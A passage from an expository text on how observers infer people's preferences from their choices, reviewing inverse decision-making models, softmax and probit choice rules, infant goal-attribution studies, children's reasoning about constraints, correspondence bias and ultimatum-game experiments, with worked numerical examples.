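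Jern, Lucas and Kemp appear to have reported the same experiment earlier, in *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning* (2011). Both papers have the same numbers of students and the same 47 choices, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

The cards show how quickly the evidence grows. Below, the chosen bag contains only X. A rank of 47 would mean that everyone thought the choice was the strongest evidence.

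| Rejected bags | Model's mean utility of X | Students' average rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 6.3 |
| A | 4.61 | 30.5 |
| A; B | 4.88 | 37.7 |
| A; B; C | 5.05 | 40.6 |
| A; B; C; D | 5.16 | 42.3 |
| A, B, C and D in one bag | 5.73 | 44.4 |

The first alternative makes by far the largest difference. Each further single candy adds less, because an observer who has seen the person choose X over A, B and C already thinks the person would probably choose X over D. Putting the four rejected candies in one bag has a larger effect, because hardly anyone would take one candy over four. The model gives that choice a probability of about 1 in 1,600 before it happens. The estimate for X still rises only to 5.73, because the person may also dislike some of the other four.

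### Why probability and surprise are not enough separately

Jern and colleagues also tried ordering the choices by only part of the calculation. One version used only the likelihood, the probability of the choice if X is the chooser's favourite. For the candies, this order had a rank correlation of −0.51 with the students' order, so it tended to be backwards. A person offered only one bag takes it with probability 1 if X is her favourite, so this version ranks forced choices as the best evidence. It also ranks choosing X over A above choosing X over both A and B, because each extra alternative makes the choice less certain.

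The other version used only surprise, meaning how improbable the choice was on average over everything the person might like. It did better, at 0.74, because taking one candy over four is both surprising and informative. But when four bags all contain X, the choice of any one of them has a probability of only 1 in 4 and is still no evidence about X. Neither version uses the likelihood ratio, which is 1 in this case.

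The form of the choice rule mattered less. With a *probit* rule, which assumes the unobserved influences on each option follow a normal distribution, the correlations were 0.97 for candies and 0.90 for shocks. A cruder rule that made probability proportional to utility gave correlations of 0.96 for candies but only 0.71 for shocks.

### Where the students and the model disagreed

Five of the cards showed only one option, and eight others had X in every option. The model treats all thirteen as equally uninformative about X, leaving X's mean utility at 4.00. The students ranked these thirteen below all the others, but they put the single-option cards lowest, with average ranks between 4 and 6, compared with 10 to 12 for the cards with X in every option. Jern and colleagues suggest that people noticed first that no choice had taken place. That seems likely, because people can see a single bag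 at a glance but have to look through several bags to find that they all contain X. Some students may also have thought that any real choice must be at least slightly informative. We can't tell from the rankings, which show which cards the students put lower but not whether they thought those cards were evidence at all.

A smaller discrepancy appears in cards where the bags shared other candies. In the model, choosing X over D is exactly as informative as choosing A, B, C and X over A, B, C and D, because the shared candies cancel. But the students' average rank fell from 30.5 with no shared candies to about 28.5 with one or two and 26.1 with three. The students may not have cancelled the shared candies completely, or fuller cards may have been harder to read. The difference is modest, given how much individual students varied.

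People might not reason as the model does, but instead count things, such as how many candies someone gave up, and combine the counts. Jern and colleagues listed ten such features and fitted a weight to each. For the candies, the model predicted the average ranking better than all ten features combined. When they fitted the weights on some cards and tested them on others, the mean correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.98 for the unfitted model. The model's advantage was much smaller for shocks. Two features were enough to beat it when fitted to all the data, and a version of the regression designed to prevent overfitting reached 0.88 on new cards, compared with the model's 0.90. The shock results are therefore much weaker evidence that people carry out the model's calculation.

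### Four ways to change the evidence

Jern and Kemp identified four features of a choice that affect how informative it is: the number of attributes in the chosen option, the number in the rejected options, how these are divided among options, and the number of separate decisions.

The second experiment by Jern and colleagues, which Jern and Kemp appear to have already reported in 2011, tested all four with candies. Each of 160 online participants saw one pair of choices, by two people who both picked the bag with X, and judged which person liked X more. The experiment used eight pairs, including all six of Newtson's arrangements. The average judgement was in the direction the model predicted for every pair, including Newtson's conflict.

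When each candy is worth 1 or 2, Rachel's choice of X over C and over E raises the estimate of X's value to her to 1.556, as in the worked example. Lee chooses a bag with A and X over a bag with B and C and a bag with D and E, which raises the estimate for him only to 1.545. The two choices were equally surprising, because each person took one of three bags that looked equally attractive beforehand. Lee's choice is slightly weaker evidence about X because it also depended on several other candies. If X is worth 2 to Rachel, neither of her other bags can be better, but Lee could value X at 2 and still prefer the bag with B and C, if A is worth 1 to him and B and C are worth 2 each.

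The predicted difference is tiny, and with only 20 participants per comparison, the experiment could not measure such differences precisely. Jern and colleagues found all eight effects statistically significant using a one-sided test, while Jern and Kemp used a different test and reported the weakest effect as marginal ($p = 0.059$). Neither analysis established that any effect was larger than another.

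Turning down an additional option adds to the evidence for X if that option contains a new candy, but dividing the same candies among more bags weakens the evidence. Taking X over a single bag of A, B and C raises the model's estimate from 4.00 to 5.52. Taking it over three separate bags raises the estimate only to 5.05, because the person could not have chosen all three candies together.

The fourth feature, repetition, matters only if people are not perfectly consistent. In the worked example, choosing X over A once raises the estimate for X to 1.51, and doing so three times raises it to 1.70, because three choices are less likely than one to be a whim or a mistake. If the observer were sure that the person always takes the better bag, the second and third choices would add nothing, because they would follow from the first.

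Jern and colleagues' third experiment tested whether people expect others to choose with perfect consistency. They gave 30 online participants eight pairs of choices that would be equally informative if the choosers always maximised utility. In one pair, for example, one person had made the same choice more often than the other. Participants could answer that the two choices were equally strong evidence, but in all eight pairs they favoured, on average, the one that the softmax model favoured. So people seem to allow for some noise in simple choices between candies. Jern and colleagues point out that they might not if the choice were between $10 and $20.

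Observers also have expectations about what most people like. *Attribution Theory*, an encyclopedia entry, describes a later version of correspondent inference theory in which Jones and Daniel McGillis treated these expectations as a separate factor. In this version, the less the observer expected the behaviour, the more confidently the observer attributes a trait. The inverse decision-making model includes expectations in the prior. In Jern and Kemp's example, Alice can win a car or a bicycle on a game show. The observer learns little if she takes the car, because nearly everyone would, but has to revise their beliefs about her preferences a great deal if she takes the bicycle. Jern and colleagues did not test this, since they told participants nothing about which candies people usually prefer.

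### When the attributes are unpleasant

The first three features reverse when people are choosing between things they want to avoid. Someone who accepts shocks X and A when she could have had B alone probably finds X fairly tolerable. If these were candies, A would be a competing reason for her choice, but because A is a shock, it is a reason against that choice.

| Change in the choice | Evidence for X if the attributes are candies | Evidence for X if they are shocks |
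|---|---|---|
| More attributes in the chosen option | Weaker | Stronger |
| More attributes in the rejected options | Stronger | Weaker |
| Same rejected attributes, divided among more options | Weaker | Stronger |
| Same choice made on more occasions | Stronger | Stronger |

Choosing X over one bag of four other candies was the strongest evidence in the set. With shocks, the same arrangement provides almost no evidence under the model, because anyone would take one shock over four. Jern and Kemp tested these reversals with 320 participants, using the eight pairs from the candy experiment. Four comparisons were statistically significant, and three of the other four were in the predicted direction.

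The students who ranked shocks also disagreed with each other more. On average, a student's ranking correlated at 0.76 with the group's, compared with 0.90 for candies. Part of the reason is that "finds X tolerable" can mean either that X is fairly bearable or that it is the least bad shock. A person who takes X and A over B must find both fairly bearable, but the choice does not show which she minds less. A person who takes X over A and over B may hate all three, though she probably hates X least. Jern and colleagues' model gives X a slightly higher average utility after the first choice, and a slightly higher probability of being the most tolerable shock after the second.

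When the students were grouped by how similar their rankings were, ten followed the first meaning closely and thirteen the second. Another six formed a group that neither meaning fitted well, and ten belonged to no sizeable group. So the model's correlation with the students' average was above 0.90 even though many of them were not doing what the model does.

### Duplicate options

The model assumes that attributes contribute separately to an option's value, but often they don't. For example, a film disc is worth little without a player. If someone chooses a bundle containing a disc, a player and X, the disc and player together explain more of the choice than their separate values would suggest, and X explains less.

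Duplicate options cause a different problem. Suppose that two corridors lead to the kitchen and one leads to the library, and the guest walks to the library. With the same utilities as before and only one corridor to each room, this choice would favour the hypothesis that she wants a book over the hypothesis that she wants tea by about 20 to 1. With the extra corridor, the softmax rule gives her choice a probability of 0.909 if she wants a book and 0.024 if she wants tea, a ratio of 37. The ratio rises, even though she has turned down the same room, because the rule treats each corridor to the kitchen as a separate rejected option.

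If she goes to the kitchen instead, the rule understates the evidence, and the ratio in favour of tea falls from 20 to 11.

Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem, which Daniel McFadden discussed in 1974. Commuters can drive or take a red bus, and then the bus company adds an identical blue one. The bus riders split between the two buses, and the drivers keep driving. The softmax rule wrongly predicts that some drivers will switch to the bus. Jern and colleagues acknowledge that their model would therefore infer a stronger preference for cars from someone who drives when there are two buses than when there is one.

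In the worked example, choosing X over A gives an estimated mean utility of 1.51. With a second, identical bag of A, the softmax rule gives 1.55, nearly as high as when the extra bag contains a different candy. As the number of bags of A grows, the estimate approaches 1.64, even though A is the only candy the person has turned down.

The softmax rule fails here because it treats the unobserved influences on each action as independent. A commuter who dislikes the smell of the red bus will probably dislike the smell of the blue one too. A probit rule can let these influences be correlated.

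Bobu and colleagues use a simpler correction in the model they tested with paths round an obstacle. They divide each option's weight by its total similarity to everything in the choice set. If $s(a, b)$ is 1 for identical options and 0 for options with nothing relevant in common, then

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta u(a)} / w(a)}{\sum_b e^{\beta u(b)} / w(b)}, \qquad w(a) = \sum_b s(a, b)$$

The sum for $w(a)$ includes $a$ itself, so an option unlike any other has $w = 1$ and keeps its full weight. Two identical corridors to the kitchen each have $w = 2$, so together they count as one option, and the ratio for the guest who walks to the library goes back to 20. If they are only half similar, each has $w = 1.5$, together they count as one and a third options, and the ratio is 26.

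The observer still has to decide what makes options similar, which is the same problem as deciding how finely to describe an outcome. If the observer measures similarity by attributes the guest doesn't care about, the correction can merge options she sees as different, or separate ones she sees as the same.

The observer should apply the correction, which merges corridors that lead to the same room, only to hypotheses in which the guest chooses by outcome. A guest who doesn't care where the corridors lead picks one at random, so she ends up in the kitchen two times out of three. Going to the library is then evidence of wanting a book over not caring by 0.953 to one third, or about 2.9 to 1. With a single corridor to each room, the ratio would be only 1.9 to 1.

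Observers may not make the correction themselves. Jern and colleagues' third experiment included choices with identical bags among the alternatives, and the average judgement moved in the direction the uncorrected softmax rule predicts. Bobu and colleagues studied how people choose, while Jern and colleagues studied what people infer from others' choices, so both results could be right. In that case, people choose as if duplicates were one option but infer too much when others turn duplicates down. Thirty participants judging abstract bags of candy provide limited evidence, though, and some may have imagined small differences between bags that the experimenters meant to be identical.

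## What infants, children and adults infer when there was no real alternative

Infants treat a choice between two objects as informative well before they can speak. The standard test comes from Amanda Woodward's *Infants selectively encode the goal object of an actor's reach* (1998). An infant watches a person repeatedly reach for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left with a ball on the right. The toys then swap places, and the person reaches either right for the bear or left for the ball. Infants tend to look longer at events they did not expect. According to *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023), six- and nine-month-olds looked longer when the person reached to the old place for the other toy.

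The observed reaches alone cannot explain this expectation. Until the swap, the bear was always on the left, so a person who wanted the bear and a person who wanted to touch the left-hand spot would have made the same reach. The likelihood ratio between those two goals is 1, however many reaches the infants saw. They must already have expected people to reach for things rather than places.

Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) point out that someone who takes the bear over the ball may want the bear, or may just want to avoid the ball. If she was only avoiding the ball, her choices don't predict what she will do when it is replaced with a new toy. Yet infants expect her to take the bear, according to *Psychological Reasoning in Infancy* (Baillargeon, Scott and Bian, 2016).

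### An object with no rival

In *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?*, Luo and Baillargeon (2005) replaced the person with a box that moved by itself. Five-month-olds who watched the box approach one of two objects looked longer when it later went to the other one. A second group saw the box approach the same object, but the other object did not appear until the test. These infants looked about equally long whichever object the box approached. According to Hernik and Southgate, other researchers have found the same pattern in infants from 3.5 to 12.5 months old, with both human and non-human agents.

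This comparison also makes it less likely that infants in the two-object condition look longer merely because they associated the hand with the toy it touched and the pairing then changed. They could form that association just as easily if the toy stood alone. *The Development of Infants' Use of Novel Verbal Information* used a one-object condition with seven-month-olds to test this possibility.

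Luo and Baillargeon concluded that the infants who saw one object attributed a goal to the box but not a preference, so these infants could not predict which of two objects it would choose. Baillargeon and colleagues still hold this view.

Inverse planning only partly supports this, because the box could also have stayed where it was. Suppose that, after subtracting the effort of moving, reaching an object is worth 2 to the box if it wants the object and −1 if it doesn't, and that staying put is worth 0. The observer initially thinks the box is equally likely to want or not want each object, and the consistency parameter is 1. After the box approaches a lone object four times, the observer should expect it to choose that object over a new one with probability 0.72. If the box instead chooses the first object over the second four times, the probability is 0.89. The probability after the lone-object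 approaches would be 0.50 only if the box had to move.

So an ideal observer who counted staying put as an alternative would expect the box to keep choosing the familiar object, though less confidently than after a real choice. Infants may not count it as an alternative, or they may form a weak expectation that doesn't show up in their looking times. (If they count a box that slides about as something that just moves, 0.50 is the right answer.)

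### Did the infants see a goal at all?

Hernik and Southgate think the infants had not attributed a goal to the agent. In Woodward's test, the agent is both persistent and selective, because it repeatedly approaches the same object and passes up another each time. When there is only one object, the agent is only persistent. If infants need selectivity to recognise a goal, those who saw only one object have no goal to carry over to the test.

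To separate the two explanations, Hernik and Southgate kept the single object but gave infants a different cue, the efficiency of the agent's route. Both infants and adults expect agents to reach their goals without unnecessary effort. Thirty-two nine-month-olds watched an animated red block approach a lone cylinder or tube four times. For half of them, a wall stood in the direct path and the block went around it. The others saw the block make the same detour with no wall there. Then the familiar object moved to the other side, and a new object appeared in its old place.

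Infants who had seen the wall looked longer when the block went to the new object, even though the wall gave them no information about whether the block preferred the familiar object or the new one. This suggests that lacking that information was not the only reason infants failed the earlier tests.

Infants might instead have seen the wall as another object that the block had rejected. In a follow-up experiment to test this, 16 more infants saw a wall too short to require the detour. The block moved as it had for the first group, but its route was now inefficient.

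| What the infants had seen | Looked longer when the block chose the new object | Mean looking time, new object | Mean looking time, familiar object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour round a wall that blocked the way | 12 of 16 | 10.8 s | 7.4 s |
| Same detour, no wall | 7 of 16 | 5.1 s | 6.0 s |
| Same detour, wall too short to require it | 8 of 16 | 7.6 s | 9.7 s |

The result is suggestive, but the groups were small. The difference between 12 of 16 infants and 7 of 16 could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.15, two-sided Fisher's exact test), so the conclusion depends on how long the infants looked. Looking-time patterns differed significantly between the blocking wall and each of the other conditions, but only barely for the short wall (p = 0.048).

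Three commentaries accompanied the paper. Hernik and Southgate's reply, *Theories, evidence and intuitions about infants' attributions of goals*, describes two of them, by Luo and Choi and by Kuhlmeier and Robson, as rejecting the paper's conclusion. Both pairs of commentators argued that infants naturally see a direct approach to a lone object as goal-directed, and need further cues only to expect the agent to keep pursuing it. Luo and Choi suggested that an agent who goes to a lot of trouble to reach an object probably likes it, and that the agent would still like it after another object appeared.

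Hernik and Southgate objected that infants did not treat the short-wall detour as a sign of liking, even though it took exactly the same path and time. This objection is weaker than it looks, because effort is evidence of liking only if the agent had to make it to get the object. A guest who climbs three flights of stairs because the kitchen is on the third floor probably wants tea quite badly. If the kitchen is next door and she climbs up and down the stairs before going there, she is either confused or wanted something upstairs. Baillargeon and colleagues similarly argue that infants infer a positive disposition only from rational effort.

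Hernik and Southgate have better evidence from other experiments, where infants expected an efficiently moving agent to make contact with a target they had never seen it reach. These infants seem to use efficiency to work out where an agent is going, without needing to predict a second trip. But this doesn't show that infants see no goal when an agent goes straight to a lone object.

Another possibility, which Hernik and Southgate credit to an anonymous reviewer, is that infants attribute a goal in both cases, but a broader one after a plain approach ("approach an object") than after an efficient detour ("approach this object"). Because the broader goal fits either choice at the test, infants who attributed it would look equally at the two outcomes. So would infants who attributed no goal, or a goal but no preference. Looking times in this test therefore can't settle the dispute, and Hernik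 and Southgate agreed with Kuhlmeier and Robson that researchers should not rely on one method.

Other methods have not produced a clear answer yet. In an eye-tracking study by Cannon and Woodward (2012), 11-month-olds saw a hand repeatedly take one of two objects. The objects then swapped places, and the hand reached out but stopped partway. The infants tended to look ahead to the object it had taken before. But Ganglmayer (2019) notes that other researchers obtained different results, so even the two-object finding depends somewhat on the measure. Looking times are also hard to interpret. In *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world*, infants who had seen a hand reach for a lone object later looked much longer when it reached for a concealed object than for a revealed one. Infants who had seen two objects showed the opposite pattern. The infants who had seen a lone object were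 therefore not indifferent between the two events, and they may simply have found the concealed object more interesting.

On either account, infants who see an agent go straight to the only object present don't reliably expect the agent to choose that object over another, but they do if the agent passed something up. By 16 months, they can combine choices into a ranking. Baillargeon and colleagues describe infants who saw an agent take a red football over a yellow one, and then a yellow one over a green one. The infants expected her to take red over green, although she had never faced that choice.

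### Toys from a box and toys out of reach

Many cases fall between a lone object and an even choice. Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010), in *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People*, varied how much of a choice there was. Preschool children saw someone take five toys of the same kind from a box in which that kind made up 18, 50 or 100 per cent of the toys. The children then had to work out which kind the person would like.

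If each toy were drawn at random from a full box, the probability of getting five of a particular kind in a row would be about 1 in 5,300 if that kind made up 18 per cent of the box, and 1 in 32 if it made up 50 per cent. At 100 per cent it would be certain. Someone who always picks that kind would take five of them whatever the percentage. The five toys therefore favour deliberate choice over random drawing by about 5,300 to 1 at 18 per cent and by 32 to 1 at 50 per cent, but not at all at 100 per cent.

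The children inferred a preference when the toys taken did not match the contents of the box, and 20-month-olds did the same in a simpler version. Seeing the person repeatedly take that kind of toy and enjoy it was not enough for them to infer a preference. These results are good evidence that children consider what else the person could have taken, but they don't show that children calculate anything like these ratios. Children might just notice that the person kept picking out rare toys.

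Pesowski, Denison and Friedman (2016), in *Young children infer preferences from a single action, but not if it is constrained*, used stories in which a character took the worse of two toys, contrary to what the children themselves would expect. Three- and four-year-olds were more likely to say that the character preferred the worse toy when the character took it than when the character took neither. They were less likely to infer that preference when a physical constraint explained why the character had not taken the better toy. If the better toy is out of reach, a person will take the worse one regardless of which they prefer.

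Children do well in these experiments, yet in everyday life they often ignore constraints and explain what people do by what those people are like. Amemiya, Heyman and Walker (2024), in *How barriers become invisible*, suggest that real constraints are often stable and that children stop noticing them. They tested 133 children aged 5 to 12. Some first saw two people who faced the same constraint as the person they would judge, while others first saw two people with more choice. The constraint either left only one option or made the other option hard to get.

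When everyone faced the same constraint, children became less sensitive to it over successive trials if the other option was merely hard to get. Children who had first seen people with more choice became more sensitive to both kinds of constraint. Seeing other people choose freely seems to draw children's attention to what is missing, although in principle it should not matter, because the children could see what the last person had available. For example, a child who has only visited houses without a library may not think of the missing library when a guest goes for tea.

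Children can also overlook a constraint when an action fits a stereotype. *Children acknowledge physical constraints less when actors behave stereotypically* (Amemiya and colleagues, 2022) examines this with gender stereotypes. Suppose a girl takes a doll from a shelf that has only dolls on it. Her action gives a child who already thinks that girls like dolls no reason to give up that belief, but it doesn't add support for it either. If the child sees twenty girls take dolls from such shelves and mistakenly counts each as new evidence, the stereotype will grow stronger even though none of the girls had a choice.

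### Essays written to order

Adults make a similar mistake in a well-known social psychology experiment. Jones and Harris gave students an essay for or against Fidel Castro's government in Cuba and asked them to estimate the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him). Some students were told that the writer had chosen which side to take, and others that the side had been assigned.

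| Essay | Writer chose the side | Someone assigned the side |
|---|---|---|
| For Castro | 59.6 | 44.1 |
| Against Castro | 17.4 | 22.9 |
| Difference | 42.2 | 21.2 |

The students took the assignment into account, since it halved the difference. But if the writers had no choice about anything, the difference should have been zero. Psychologists call this tendency to infer a lasting attitude or trait from constrained behaviour the *correspondence bias*. Bauman and Skitka (2010), in *Making Attributions for Behaviors*, also found it in a national sample of American adults.

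Whether it is an error to infer writers' views from essays they were assigned depends on how constrained the writers were. Writers who are assigned a side still choose which arguments to use and how hard to try. If a supporter of Castro who has to defend him would write a persuasive essay 90 per cent of the time, and an opponent 60 per cent of the time, a persuasive essay is evidence, by a ratio of 1.5 to 1, that the writer supports him. The observer can therefore learn a little about a writer's view from how well the essay is argued, though nothing from which side it takes.

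Walker, Smith and Vul develop a more general defence in *The "fundamental attribution error" is rational in an uncertain world* (2015). An observer seldom knows exactly how much pressure a situation exerts. If there is some chance that a writer who hated Castro would have refused the assignment, then a completed essay is evidence that the writer did not hate him. The observer should therefore make some inference from the behaviour. The same reasoning applies to a guest who might have stayed in her chair.

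These defences work less well for experiments in which the participants impose the constraint themselves. In *Perceiver-induced constraint* (1986), Daniel Gilbert and Edward Jones had participants signal to another person which of two prepared answers to read aloud, one liberal and one conservative. The reader had neither written the answers nor chosen between them, so participants had almost no evidence of the reader's own views, except perhaps tone of voice. They still thought those views leaned towards the answers they had told the reader to give.

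People therefore seem to infer more than the evidence supports. The size of the error in the Castro experiment is harder to judge, because nobody measured how much better supporters would have written than opponents. Some of the 21-point difference could be reasonable, since the essays may have contained some information about their writers.

### The same offer with different alternatives

In essay experiments, researchers ask people what they infer, but Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, measured what people would pay to punish someone. They used a version of the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a way to divide ten points, worth real money, and a responder either accepts it or rejects it and leaves both with nothing. Proposers could choose between only two divisions. One was always 8/2 (eight points for the proposer and two for the responder),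 and the other varied.

| What else the proposer could have offered | Responders who rejected 8/2 |
|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44.4% |
| 2/8 | 26.7% |
| 8/2 (no different offer) | 18.0% |
| 10/0 | 8.9% |

People rejected the 8/2 offer about five times as often when the proposer could have split the points equally as when the only alternative was for the proposer to keep everything. A responder who cared only about the final division would treat the offer the same way in every game.

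The game with no different offer is the two corridors to the kitchen. A greedy proposer and a generous one both have to offer 8/2, so the offer is no evidence about which one the responder is facing. The 18 per cent who rejected it must therefore have had some other reason, most obviously that they disliked getting so much less than the other player. (A few may have made a mistake, or carried over their annoyance from the other games, since the same people played all four.)

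This gives a baseline for the rest. With 5/5 available, the rejection rate was 26 percentage points higher for the same division of points. The natural explanation is that responders took the choice of 8/2 over 5/5 as a sign of greed and were willing to give up two points to punish it. With 2/8 available, the rate was only about nine percentage points above the baseline. Few people would blame a proposer for refusing the small share, and most proposers in that game did refuse it.

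The 10/0 game needs more caution. Responders rejected 8/2 half as often as in the baseline (8.9 per cent against 18), which suggests that they gave proposers credit for not keeping everything. But there were only 45 responders, so the difference is four people. The proposers also deserved little credit, since nearly all responders would have rejected 10/0 and a proposer who cared only about money would also have offered 8/2.

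Responders might also react to the alternatives without inferring anything about intentions. Someone who could have received five points may be more disappointed with two, whoever was responsible. Researchers can test this by making the choice at random, which keeps the forgone option but removes the proposer's reasons for passing it up. Two studies found differences that disappointment alone can't explain. *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (Blount, 1995) used a similar method and found that people would accept less from a random device than from a person who stood to gain. In a different game, *Testing theories of fairness* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2008) found that players rewarded generous moves and punished harmful ones much less when a roll of the dice had determined them.

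In *Outcomes versus intentions* (2007), Matthias Sutter repeated the 2003 games with children, teenagers and university students. All three groups responded to what the proposer could have offered instead, but the children and teenagers rejected unequal offers much more often overall. A child's rejection of an 8/2 offer is therefore weaker evidence than an adult's that the responder judged the proposer greedy.

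## When the end is the same but the means differ

Two corridors to the same kitchen usually differ in some way. One may be longer, or have a slippery floor, or have paintings on its walls. A guest may have a good reason for choosing one over the other, and an observer can learn about that reason without learning whether she is going to the kitchen for tea.

Whether two actions have the same outcome depends on how finely the observer describes the outcome. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, point out that goals form a hierarchy. For example, a woman reaches for the coffee maker to get coffee, which she wants for a more general goal, such as happiness. Reaching with her left hand or her right has the same outcome if the observer describes it as "she has coffee", but not if the description includes which wrist takes the weight. Her choice of hand may therefore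 reveal that she has a sore wrist, but it doesn't show whether she wants coffee.

Very fine descriptions also cause trouble, because an observer who tracks every floor tile can explain any walk by supposing that the guest wanted to tread on exactly those tiles. There are so many possible goals of this kind that each has a tiny prior, so the observer should consider them only when simpler goals explain the walk badly.

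### Taking the longer corridor

Suppose both corridors lead to the kitchen and the guest has to leave the sitting room. The short corridor costs her 1 and the long one costs 3. The long one has paintings, which are worth 4 to a guest who wants to see them and nothing to anyone else. Let $v$ be the value of reaching the kitchen and $w$ the value of the paintings. Then

$$u(\text{long}) - u(\text{short}) = (v + w - 3) - (v - 1) = w - 2$$

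The value of the kitchen cancels, so under the softmax rule with the consistency parameter at 1, only $w - 2$ affects which way she goes.

| What the guest wants | Probability that she takes the long corridor |
|---|---|
| Tea | 0.12 |
| A book | 0.12 |
| Tea, and a look at the paintings | 0.88 |
| A book, and a look at the paintings | 0.88 |

If she takes the long corridor, the likelihood ratio between tea and a book is 1, but the ratio in favour of wanting to see the paintings is about 7.4. An observer who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that she wanted to see them should now think there is a 45 per cent chance. If she takes the short corridor, the figure drops to 1.5 per cent. (This assumes that an interest in paintings is unrelated to a taste for tea. If art lovers were also tea drinkers, the route would be indirect evidence about tea.)

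From her choice, the observer can infer that the paintings probably make up for the extra walk, but not how much she likes them. She might love them and hate walking, or like them mildly and enjoy the exercise. She might also be avoiding something in the short corridor. To distinguish these explanations, the observer would have to see her choose again with the paintings moved or the lengths changed.

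### The principle of rational action

The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra proposed that people, including infants, expect an agent to reach its goal by the most efficient means the situation allows. They call this the *principle of rational action*. It explains why infants who saw a block go round a wall treated the detour differently when the wall was missing. It also gives observers a reason to look for a further goal whenever an agent doesn't take an easier way.

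In the inverse-planning framework, the principle amounts to assuming a high consistency parameter. With the parameter at 3 instead of 1, a guest with no interest in the paintings takes the long corridor only about once in 400 times. Seeing a guest take it would then raise the probability that she wants to see the paintings from 10 per cent to 98 per cent. An observer who expects people to be efficient will therefore infer a lot from a detour, and too much if the guest was just daydreaming.

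The best-known test of the principle in infants uses a lamp that lights up when touched. In an earlier study, 14-month-olds watched a woman switch on such a lamp by bending down and touching it with her forehead. A week later, about two thirds of them did the same, although using a hand would have been easier. In *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, Gergely, Bekkering and Király proposed that the infants had noticed that her hands were free and concluded that using her head must have some advantage.

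In 2002, they tested this by adding a condition in which the woman pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. When her hands were free, 69 per cent of infants copied the head touch, compared with 21 per cent when her hands were occupied. The lamp lit up in both conditions, and all the infants also used their hands to light it.

An ideal observer would treat the two conditions differently because their likelihood ratios differ. Suppose a woman with free hands would use her head 80 per cent of the time if doing so had some advantage and 2 per cent of the time if it had none. Her head touch is then 40 times as likely if there is an advantage as if there is none, so the ratio is 40. If her hands are occupied, she has to use her head either way, so the ratio is 1.

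Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, replicated the difference but argued that infants were distracted by the strange sight of a woman wrapped in a blanket. They added two conditions to test this. In one, the woman was already wrapped up during a five-minute warm-up game, so infants could get used to the sight. In the other, her hands were free, but two red smiley faces were on the table.

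| Condition | Infants who copied the head touch |
|---|---|
| Hands free | 10 of 14 |
| Hands occupied | 4 of 14 |
| Hands occupied, infants used to the blanket | 11 of 15 |
| Hands free, smiley faces on the table | 8 of 15 |

The third condition is a serious problem for the rational explanation. The woman's hands were just as occupied as before, and the infants had had longer to notice, yet most of them copied her. The smiley-face result is weaker evidence because it did not differ significantly from either original condition. Beisert and colleagues think their findings rule out the rational explanation, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from 15 infants. The infants might also have thought that a woman who stayed wrapped up for so long could have put the blanket down if she had wanted to use her hands.

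Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2011, *motor resonance*, the idea that seeing an action activates the observer's own way of doing it. Infants need to rest their hands on the table to bend down to the lamp, so they may copy the action more readily when the demonstrator's hands are also on the table. Paulus and colleagues found the most copying in the two conditions where the demonstrator's hands were on the table, including one in which each hand held a ball. In another paper that year, they argued that infants' copying depends on both a similar posture and a visible effect of the action. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) replied in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* that the second paper's results had other explanations. Motor resonance also does not explain why infants who were used to the blanket copied a woman whose hands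 were underneath it.

A later study, *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, again found that infants could copy an unfamiliar action, but no evidence that they reasoned about its efficiency. The original difference between free and occupied hands has therefore held up in replications better than the explanation for it. Experiments on infants' expectations about efficient routes are better evidence for the principle, since they don't depend on what infants choose to copy.

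### When the movement is the goal

Some actions are not an efficient way to achieve anything outside the agent's own body. A dancer may end up where she started, and if the observer describes the outcome as her final position, she could have achieved it by standing still. Dancing then differs from standing still only in the movements and the effort they take.

Schachner and Carey tested whether adults would conclude that the movements themselves were the goal. In their first experiment, 128 people watched an animated character called Tim jump, slide left and back, jump, slide right and back, and so on. For 26 of them, the scene contained coloured balls and boxes, so Tim appeared to be sorting the balls by colour. The other 102 saw the same movements in an empty space.

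All 26 people who saw the balls said Tim intended to sort them, and none mentioned the movements as his goal. Of those who saw the empty space, 50 said he intended to make the movements, for example "to jump and roll around". Thirty-three named an external goal, such as reaching or seeing something that wasn't visible, and seven of them also named the movements. Only two said he had no intention.

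People's predictions suggest they meant these answers. Schachner and Carey showed them Tim's next movement and asked if they had expected it. Of those who had named only the movements as his goal, 84 per cent expected him to keep alternating between left and right, while 92 per cent of those who thought he was sorting balls expected him to break the pattern, because the next ball belonged in the box on the other side.

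In a second experiment, 30 participants saw Tim make the same movements while he was asleep and a machine pushed him around. None of them thought the movements were his goal, compared with 14 of another 30 who saw him move by himself. So people don't infer that movements are the goal just because they are inefficient; they must also think the agent meant to make them.

Schachner and Carey use Bayes' rule to explain why movement comes last on the list of explanations. Suppose a computer prints either random even numbers or random powers of two, and it prints 16 and 64. Both hypotheses allow these numbers, but between 2 and 100 there are 50 even numbers and only six powers of two, so the evidence favours powers of two by $(50/6)^2$, or about 69 to 1. "He wants to make some movement or other" is like the hypothesis about even numbers, because it fits whatever Tim does. The hypothesis that he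 is sorting balls by colour fits very few sequences, so a matching sequence strongly favours it.

The same reasoning applies to a guest who takes the long corridor. If there are paintings or anything else of interest on the way, an observer should consider them as a possible reason before concluding that she just likes long corridors.

### What an agent will pay for a goal

The effort an agent makes can also show how much it wants the outcome itself, as with the stairs to the third-floor kitchen, but only if the agent could have gone without the outcome and had no easier way to get it. If the short corridor is closed and the guest can stay in her chair, taking the long corridor suggests that tea is worth at least 3 to her.

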